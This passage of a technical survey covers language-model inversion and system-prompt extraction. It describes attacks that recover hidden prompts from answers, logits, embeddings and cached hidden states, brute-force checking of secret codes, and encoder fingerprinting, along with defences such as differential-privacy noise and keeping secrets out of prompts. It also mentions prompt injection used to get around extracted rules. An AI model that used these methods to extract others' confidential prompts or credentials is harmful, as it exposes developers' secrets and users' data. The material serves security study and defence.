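With the target's weights, an attacker can use the target itself as the decoder. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method of this kind called Inv2A. An encoder turns answers into vectors, and the target, Llama 2 7B Chat, takes those vectors as input and writes a prompt. The first stage of training brings together the vectors of different answers to the same prompt, and the second trains the encoder to produce vectors from which Llama 2 can write the right prompt. The training data included 15,000 prompts from each of eight collections. From a single answer, Inv2A exactly recovered 10.4% of user prompts on average, compared with 4.0% for output2prompt in the same test.

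Li and Klabjan (2024), in *Reverse Prompt Engineering*, used five answers and no training. They tested answers from GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B Chat, and used GPT-3.5 to do the guessing:

1. GPT-3.5 reads the five answers and proposes five candidate prompts.
2. The attacker runs each candidate and scores it by how many words its answer shares with the originals. The score is halfway between the average and the best match, so a candidate can do well by closely matching just one answer.
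3. GPT-3.5 describes how the new answers differ from the originals and revises the candidates accordingly. The attacker keeps the best ones and repeats steps 2 and 3.

Five rounds take about 230 queries per prompt. On a mixed set of 100 prompts to GPT-3.5, the recovered prompts had an average cosine similarity of 0.90 to the originals. Li and Klabjan used no word-level score.

In July 2026, Suhail and colleagues presented previous-token prediction (PTP), in which they trained a model from scratch to write text backwards. For training data, they had the target, a small chat model called Qwen3-0.6B, continue from each of the roughly 150,000 tokens in its vocabulary, then reversed the results. They also fine-tuned the backwards model on 400 prompts from the ShareGPT collection, paired with the target's answers. Given a single answer, the backwards model continues from it until it has written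 a prompt.

In a test on 100 user prompts, PTP had a BLEU score of 63.1 and the best version of output2prompt had 40.6. Suhail and colleagues also report an exact match of 64.8% for PTP, but this can't be the share of prompts recovered completely. A completely recovered prompt has a token F1 of 1, so the average F1 would have to be at least 64.8%, but they report 63.6%. The exact match and F1 scores may instead compare tokens position by position.

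They also tested whether the recovered prompts reproduce the original answers. They ran each recovered prompt through Qwen3-0.6B and compared the new answer with the old one:

| Attack | Prompt BLEU | Prompt cosine | Answer BLEU | Answer cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PTP | 63.1 | 0.86 | 64.9 | 0.88 |
| Output2prompt | 40.6 | 0.89 | 33.6 | 0.86 |
| Reverse prompt engineering | 2.4 | 0.65 | 14.4 | 0.89 |

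Reverse prompt engineering recovered almost none of the original wording, but the answers its prompts produced had about the same cosine similarity to the original answers as PTP's did, though with a wide margin of error. So a prompt in different words can still lead to an answer on the same subject. PTP's answer scores are high partly because its near-perfect reconstructions lead to similar answers. Scoring only the imperfect reconstructions would better test whether a different prompt can produce a similar answer.

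### Searching with the model's weights

An attacker with the target model's weights can also search for the prompt directly. *GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) presents SODA, which searches for an input that makes the model produce the same logits as the hidden prompt did. Logits are the scores that softmax turns into probabilities. SODA needs no trained decoder.

Like Song and Raghunathan's direct search on text embeddings, SODA gradually adjusts a weighted mix of tokens at each position. At each step it takes the top token at every position and checks whether the resulting text gives a matching output. To avoid getting stuck, it keeps pulling the mix back towards equal weights and periodically restarts from a random point. With full logits, a match is strong evidence that the text is the correct input, and Skapars and colleagues found no false positives in their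 tests.

On TinyStories-33M, a very small model trained on children's stories, SODA recovered 79.5% of random sequences of up to ten tokens from the logits of one output token. The next-best method recovered 19.7%. SODA did better on natural text of the same length, recovering 95.7% of extracts from children's stories and 87.6% of extracts from Reddit comments. With several restarts, it recovered some natural texts of up to 17 tokens.

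That limit is still short for a system prompt, and success falls quickly as the input gets longer. SODA recovered 13.6% of random ten-token sequences from TinyStories-33M and none from Qwen-2.5-3B, the largest model tested. On texts of 15 to 24 tokens containing invented personal details, it recovered no text completely and less than 1% of the private tokens. The attacker must also know the prompt's length or try many lengths.

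Skapars and colleagues also measured how much each kind of output helps. They used random inputs of fewer than four tokens and 25 tokens of output:

| What the attacker sees for each output token | Exact match (%) |
|---|---|
| The token only | 14.8 |
| The highest logit | 43.8 |
| The five highest logits | 85.7 |
| All logits | 96.2 |

Even a few scores per token can help a lot, at least for very short inputs. With text alone, SODA recovered only 3.6% of random inputs of up to ten tokens.

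### Results on system prompts

System prompts are harder to recover than user prompts. They are usually longer, and the answer also depends on the user's message.

For output2prompt, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write 26,000 system prompts based on the names and descriptions of real apps in OpenAI's GPT Store, and trained the decoder on 25,000 of them. For each hidden prompt, they asked GPT-3.5 four ordinary questions, such as what it could be used for, and requested 16 short replies to each, for a total of 64. They also tested the decoder on 29 real GPT Store prompts and 103 public prompts that tell a model to play a role.

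Ye and colleagues trained Inv2A on 15,000 of the synthetic prompts and used eight answers per test prompt. Nazir and colleagues ran PILS with 64 steps and the decoder they had trained on general instructions. PTP has no system-prompt results. All scores in the table are out of 100. The last column gives the scores after further training on 50 prompts of the same kind.

| Test prompts | Attack | Target | BLEU | Token F1 | Token F1 after further training |
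|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Output2prompt | GPT-3.5 | 36.8 | 73.8 | – |
| Synthetic | Inv2A | Llama 2 7B Chat | 24.3 | 53.3 | – |
| GPT Store | Output2prompt | GPT-3.5 | 6.4 | 37.6 | 36.3 |
| GPT Store | PILS | Llama 2 7B Chat | 10.8 | 34.1 | 43.7 |
| Role prompts | Output2prompt | GPT-3.5 | 2.1 | 28.8 | 47.9 |
| Role prompts | PILS | Llama 2 7B Chat | 7.7 | 38.3 | 50.7 |

The scores on synthetic prompts are probably too high to represent performance on real ones. One model wrote all the synthetic prompts from the same instruction, which asked for about 200 tokens and a fixed opening phrase, so a decoder could learn much of their style without any evidence about a particular prompt. On real GPT Store prompts, output2prompt's token F1 was about half what it was on synthetic prompts, and its BLEU score was less than a fifth. Even a token F1 in the 30s may partly reflect common words.

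Only Ye and colleagues report exact matches on system prompts. In their test, Inv2A recovered 2 of 500 prompts exactly (0.4%), and output2prompt recovered none. Yet GPT-4o judged 94.2% of Inv2A's reconstructions similar to the originals, so these attacks may be good enough to copy an app even when they can't recover its instructions word for word.

A language model is not a very reliable judge of whether two prompts would produce similar outputs. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the original and recovered prompts would probably do so, and it answered yes for 77.2% of the role prompts. After further training, token F1 on these prompts rose by 19 points, but the share of yes answers fell to 54.5%. Zhang and colleagues describe this score as noisy. Running both prompts and comparing the answers, as Suhail and colleagues did with user prompts, would be a more direct test.

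Nazir and colleagues think that system prompts are harder to recover because developers train models not to reveal them. Their results suggest that the decoder's training also matters, because 50 more training examples raised PILS's token F1 by 12 points on role prompts and 10 on GPT Store prompts.

Reconstructions of long system prompts also lose detail. Zhang and colleagues tested output2prompt on synthetic prompts that averaged 433 tokens, and the reconstructions averaged only 204. Their cosine similarity to the originals was 0.974, almost the same as the 0.978 for prompts of the usual length, so a developer who checked only that score would not notice how much text was missing.

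Li and Klabjan also used only cosine similarity to test system-prompt recovery on 100 role prompts. Reverse prompt engineering scored about 0.85, slightly above output2prompt with 64 answers. Both scores are hard to interpret because cosine similarity can be high even when token overlap is low. With the same text-embedding model, GPT-4's guesses in Morris and colleagues' study scored 0.79 on user prompts, with a token F1 of only 25.

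Rules that limit what a model may say are especially hard to recover. One role prompt told the model to draw objects using only text characters and to give no explanations. All five answers were the same drawing of a cat. Reverse prompt engineering produced a request to draw that cat, which captured the immediate task but missed the general rule and the ban on explanations.

An instruction that never affects the answers can't be recovered from them. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a prompt that makes the model act as a historian until the user types "CHANGE", and as a technology forecaster after that. Output2prompt would recover only the historian's role unless the attacker happened to type the keyword.

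Logprobs could in principle reveal more in such cases. Two system prompts with different keywords almost never lead to exactly the same hidden state, so their full logprobs should differ slightly even when the answers are identical. It is unknown whether a decoder could recover the keyword from such a small difference, because the published PILS scores cover whole prompts and don't report results for hidden conditions or codes separately.

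## What would a recovery rate say about a system prompt's exposure?

A recovery rate measures what an attacker can learn from a vector they already have. It leaves out how likely they are to get that vector, and for most system prompts this is probably the larger obstacle. Exposure depends on both:

chance of exposure = chance of getting the vector × chance of learning the secret from it

Suppose a stored vector has a 2% chance of leaking within a year, and an attack can recover the prompt from 25% of such vectors. The chance of the prompt being exposed this way is then 0.5% a year. Halving either number would halve the risk, but most inversion research measures only the attack's success rate.

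### Who can get the vector?

Few attackers would come across a system prompt's mean input embedding. Language models don't use this average, so it exists only if someone computes it, for example as a quick way to find duplicate prompts. The program that computes it already holds the prompt's token IDs, so an attacker who broke into that program could read the prompt directly. The average is a risk only if someone stores it or sends it somewhere the text doesn't go.

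Text-embedding vectors are far more common, but most represent documents and users' questions. Applications store them mainly for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), finding passages related to a question and adding them to the prompt. A system prompt gets a vector if a developer keeps a searchable library of prompts or runs a semantic cache on whole requests. A semantic cache stores each request's vector with its answer and reuses that answer when a new request has a similar vector. If the developer embeds only the user's message, the cached vector contains nothing about the system prompt.

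The text is often stored beside the vector. A RAG database usually keeps each passage because the model needs the text, and request logs often contain the whole prompt. Someone who copies these records doesn't need inversion. Inversion matters when only the vectors leak, for instance because a company encrypts the text but not the vectors.

Sharing a vector database adds another risk. OWASP, a non-profit foundation, warns in *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* that one group's search can return another group's embeddings. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, login checks may not be enough to stop an attacker from learning something about another customer's files.

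Providers sometimes keep hidden states on their servers after a request ends. Every request to an application starts with the same system prompt, so providers save its intermediate results instead of recomputing them. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers moving from older models to set a 30-minute lifetime for this cache. Such caches generally hold vectors for every token position, so a leak would resemble the setting in which SipIt recovered whole prompts. In distributed inference, the server's operator receives the hidden states in normal use, without a leak.

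Official interfaces give outsiders much less. OpenAI's *Create a model response* reference page lists extra data that developers can request, including logprobs, search results and an encrypted copy of the model's reasoning, but not input embeddings or hidden states. Even logprobs are unavailable for two of the newest models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. OpenAI tells developers to remove the logprob settings unless reasoning effort is "none", which neither model supports. Three other models in the family do support it, so they can presumably still return logprobs.

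Google's support for logprobs is less clear. In the forum post *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, J_Kvt reports getting no logprobs from Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash, though the older 2.5 Flash still returned them. In another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a developer reports that they had stopped working on 2.5 as well.

Exposure also depends on who receives the logprobs. They go to the developer who calls the model and usually wrote the system prompt. A user of the finished app sees the logprobs only if the developer passes them on.

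Embedding services return vectors only for texts the customer submits, so they can help an attacker train a decoder or check guesses but don't reveal anyone else's prompt. Using one can still add a place where a vector might leak. Anthropic, for example, offers no embedding model and points customers to Voyage AI, so a company that runs its chatbot on Claude has to use another model or service if it wants a vector for its prompt.

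### What could the attacker learn?

OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* gives the example of a bank chatbot whose system prompt contains a daily transaction limit of $5,000 and a total loan amount of $10,000. An attacker with a vector for this prompt could succeed in several ways, and each needs a different measure:

| Exposure | In the bank example | Suitable measure |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | The chatbot handles transactions and loans | Whether a reader of the reconstruction can name the app's purpose |
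| Rules | The daily limit is $5,000 | Share of rules recovered with their numbers and exceptions |
| Secret string | A database password, if the prompt contains one | Exact match on the string alone |
| Function | A competitor can build a chatbot that behaves the same way | Similarity of the two chatbots' answers to new questions |
| Confirmed guess | The bank uses a particular public template | Rates of correct matches and false alarms |

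A reconstruction that gives the limit as $500 reveals the topic and probably most of the function, but gets the rule wrong. A reconstruction consisting of the password and unrelated words would have a far lower token F1, but could do the bank much more harm.

An attacker may not need a vector to learn a prompt's rules. OWASP considers it almost certain that people can work out many of the guardrails and formatting rules just by using the application. For example, someone could find the bank's transfer limit by trying larger and larger amounts.

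### Checking a guess without inverting anything

Suppose an attacker has the text-embedding vector of a shop's system prompt, knows which encoder produced it, and knows the prompt's wording except for a four-digit discount code. They can embed all 10,000 possible versions and look for the vector that matches, without a decoder or any training.

Guessing a four-digit code is also cheap. At the 2023 OpenAI prices mentioned earlier, 10,000 guesses of 70 tokens each would cost 7 cents. Trying every six-digit code would cost $7. A code of ten random letters and digits has about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ possibilities, which would cost about $26 billion to try. The number of possible codes protects the secret here, so a low recovery rate for the encoder doesn't show that a four-digit code is safe.

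An exact match is much stronger evidence than a close one. If a company edited a public template, the template's vector may be the nearest of a thousand candidates without matching exactly. The attacker then knows the likely source but not the edits. If the attacker has a few words of the shop's prompt wrong, all 10,000 vectors will be slightly off, and the vector for the right code may not be the nearest.

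Keeping the encoder's name secret is a weak defence. The method that Raelijohn and colleagues used to identify an encoder needs only the documents that a search returns, without their order or similarity scores. The attacker runs the same query through each candidate encoder on the same public documents, then compares the two sets of results with the Jaccard index:

J = documents in both sets / documents in either set

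If the real system returns documents A, B and C and a candidate returns A, B and D, then J = 2/4 = 0.5, and the attacker can rule that candidate out. The query doesn't have to make sense, and the types that Raelijohn and colleagues tried include random letters and commands such as "Short answer only". Some queries still distinguished the encoders when a second model re-ranked the results. The method works only if the true encoder is on the attacker's list, but the researchers point out that vendors often publish which encoders they support.

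### A clause and a key

Suppose an attack recovers each token of a prompt with probability 0.9, independently of the others. It then recovers a whole passage of k tokens with probability 0.9ᵏ, which is about 12% for a 20-token clause and 66% for a 4-token key.

Real errors aren't independent, which can change both figures a lot. Some prompts are easier to recover than others. If an attack gets every token right in half of the prompts and 80% right in the other half, its average is still 90%, but it recovers 20-token clauses in full about 51% of the time. Errors also cluster within a prompt, because after one wrong word a decoder may generate more wrong words that fit it.

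Vec2text's results suggest that its errors cluster strongly. Its token F1 was 84 on web passages averaging 81 tokens, and it recovered 8.0% of the passages exactly. If each token had an independent 84% chance of being right, it would recover fewer than one 81-token passage in a million exactly. Token F1 only roughly approximates per-token accuracy, and some passages were shorter than average, but neither is likely to explain such a large gap.

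A key can also be harder to recover than the text around it. If a 100-token prompt contains a four-token key, an attack that recovers 92% of the ordinary tokens and 42% of the key's tokens has an average recovery rate of 90%. If errors within the key are independent, the attack recovers the whole key only about 3% of the time, not the 66% calculated from the average.

Losing the order of the tokens does little to protect a short key. An attacker who has recovered a key's four tokens from a mean input embedding has at most 4! = 24 orders to try, and would have a 21% chance of success even on a login page that blocks them after five attempts. The attacker may first have to work out which tokens belong to the key. If ten of the recovered tokens look out of place, there are 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 ways to choose and arrange four of them, which a program can still easily try if nothing limits its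 attempts. A key made of twelve different tokens would have about 479 million orders.

### Long prompts and shared templates

System prompts often run to hundreds of tokens, and exact match is a poor measure of exposure at that length because it can make a mostly recovered prompt look safe. If an attack gets each of 500 tokens right with probability 0.99, independently, it recovers the whole prompt less than 1% of the time, but it recovers a given 20-token clause in full 82% of the time and a 4-token key 96% of the time.

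A high recovery rate on short prompts can overstate the exposure of a long system prompt. Error rates per token tend to rise with length, as they did for vec2text. Many text-embedding models also ignore everything beyond a maximum input length, so a secret after that point doesn't affect the vector. But results on short texts are relevant if a system splits a long prompt into short pieces and embeds each one, and they may be relevant if the hidden states at every position leak.

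Shared templates raise scores and can also make the attack more dangerous. An attacker who knows 450 of a prompt's 500 tokens from a public template only has to fill in the other 50, as in the discount code example. The developer should therefore test against an attacker who already has the template, and score only the 50 tokens the developer added.

### Should a system prompt be secret?

OWASP advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. Passwords and other credentials shouldn't be in it. If the prompt defines what different users may do, the main flaw is that the application relies on a language model to enforce those permissions. In the bank example, the system that moves the money should enforce the $5,000 limit, so a customer who knows the limit still can't exceed it.

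The 2026 edition, which OWASP (2026) published in August, keeps this position and broadens it. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security company's summary, the entry is now called "Hidden Context Exposure" and also covers descriptions of the model's tools and policy text that the application retrieves. It ranks eighth of ten. Three quarters of the ranking comes from a vote among practitioners and one quarter from recorded incidents, so the rank mainly reflects practitioners' concerns.

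Some system prompts are already public. Anthropic publishes those for its Claude apps, and OWASP links to collections of other companies' leaked prompts.

There is still a commercial case for confidentiality. A company may have spent months testing its wording and not want a competitor to have it for free. A prompt may also mention an unreleased product or list what a content filter looks for. OWASP's own scenarios give some support for confidentiality. In one, an attacker extracts a prompt that bans offensive content, external links and running code, then gets around the bans with prompt injection, which is text written to override a model's instructions. Knowing the rules presumably made the attack easier. Invicti reports that the 2026 edition treats exposure as making other attacks worse.

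These positions are compatible if the developer plans for the prompt to leak and treats secrecy as a bonus. Secrecy is most useful for protecting the prompt's exact wording and less useful for protecting its function, since anyone can observe the app's answers and imitate them. It's too weak to protect a password in the prompt, because a single leak can cause harm.

### What protections cost

The most reliable protection is to keep the secret out of the prompt. A shop's chatbot can check a discount code without having the code in its prompt, by passing the customer's entry to an ordinary program that returns yes or no. If the chatbot has to hand out codes, a program can check whether the customer is eligible and insert the code after the model has written its reply. This takes some extra engineering, but no vector computed from the prompt can then contain the code.

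Access control makes it harder to get the vector. OWASP recommends permission checks inside the vector database, strict separation between groups of users, and search logs that nobody can alter. It gives no measurements of how much these controls reduce leaks, and they don't stop an insider with legitimate access.

Adding noise makes the vector less useful to an attacker, but also to its owner. The usual guarantee is a form of differential privacy. A mechanism M that adds random noise satisfies it if, for any two inputs x and x′ and any set of outputs O,

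Pr[M(x) ∈ O] ≤ e^(ε·d(x, x′)) × Pr[M(x′) ∈ O]

Here d is a distance, so similar inputs must produce similar output distributions. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. With the standard mechanism, halving ε doubles the typical size of the noise.

Tsai, Hsiao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks*, tried to get more protection from the same amount of noise. Their method, SPARSE, works in three steps:

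1. The owner lists sensitive words, such as names or diseases. The system collects sentences containing them and makes a copy of each with those words removed.
2. A classifier learns to tell the originals from the copies using as few coordinates of their vectors as possible. This gives each coordinate a sensitivity score.
3. The system adds more noise to the sensitive coordinates and less to the others.

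SPARSE was tested against vec2text on GTR-base vectors. Leakage in the table is the percentage of sensitive tokens the attack predicted correctly. Usefulness is the score on STS12, a standard test of whether vectors capture how similar two sentences are.

| ε | Leakage, uniform noise | Leakage, SPARSE | Usefulness, uniform noise | Usefulness, SPARSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 60.1 | 60.1 | 74.3 | 74.3 |
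| 20 | 38.2 | 37.0 | 72.5 | 73.3 |
| 10 | 22.3 | 19.3 | 60.7 | 65.3 |
| 5 | 7.4 | 4.3 | 29.3 | 34.1 |

A moderate amount of noise reduces usefulness only slightly. At ε = 20, SPARSE cut leakage by more than a third while usefulness fell by one point. Cutting leakage by over 90% reduced usefulness by more than half. The loss also depends on the task. On a set of financial questions, SPARSE at ε = 10 reduced leakage from 77.4% to 31.6%, but usefulness fell by 30%.

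SPARSE has a small advantage over uniform noise. Tsai and colleagues write that other methods achieved only a 22% reduction at ε = 10, but their table shows that 22% is the leakage that remained, about three percentage points more than with SPARSE.

The choice of attack matters more. At ε = 10, vec2text's leakage fell to 19.3%, but a simpler attack that predicts each word separately still had 29.6%, although it was the weaker attack without noise. A developer who tested the noise only against vec2text, because it was the stronger attack on clean vectors, would overestimate the protection.

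Secrets that the owner didn't list may get little protection. A coordinate with a sensitivity score of zero gets almost no noise, and with Tsai and colleagues' settings, the exponent in the formal guarantee can be 1,000 times larger for a change in that coordinate. They describe this guarantee as comparable to that of uniform noise, up to a constant. When the owner listed particular weekdays, leakage fell by 76% for those words, 46% for similar words and 12% for unrelated ones. A random discount code has no obvious similar words, and the published tests focus on names and personal details.

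Noise that stops inversion may not stop an attacker from confirming a guess. Suppose two candidate prompts have vectors a distance D apart, and the system adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each coordinate. An attacker who picks the candidate nearer to the noisy vector is wrong with probability

Φ(−D / 2σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Take a 768-coordinate vector of length 1, and noise that is typically just as long. If the candidates have a cosine similarity of 0.9, the attacker is wrong less than once in a billion tries. At 0.99, the error rate is still only 2.5%. So this much noise might hide a discount code, since prompts that differ only in the code have very similar vectors, but it would hardly hide which of two templates a company used.

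Withholding logprobs removes the evidence that some of the strongest output-based attacks need. SODA, for example, did far worse with text alone than with full logits. Attacks that use only the answers still work. Withholding logprobs also hurts developers who use them to judge how confident a model is. One of the developers who complained about Gemini had been requesting five logprobs per token for what seems to be a classifier.

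A proxy prompt is a substitute that makes the model give roughly the same answers as the original. It can be a different text or a sequence of vectors that the developer has optimized. If the application runs only the proxy, an attacker who inverts a leaked vector gets the proxy's wording instead of the original's. This hides the original phrasing, but a competitor could copy the app just as well with the proxy. The developer also has to check that the proxy makes the model follow every rule, including those that rarely apply, and any code the model has to repeat must still be recoverable from the proxy.
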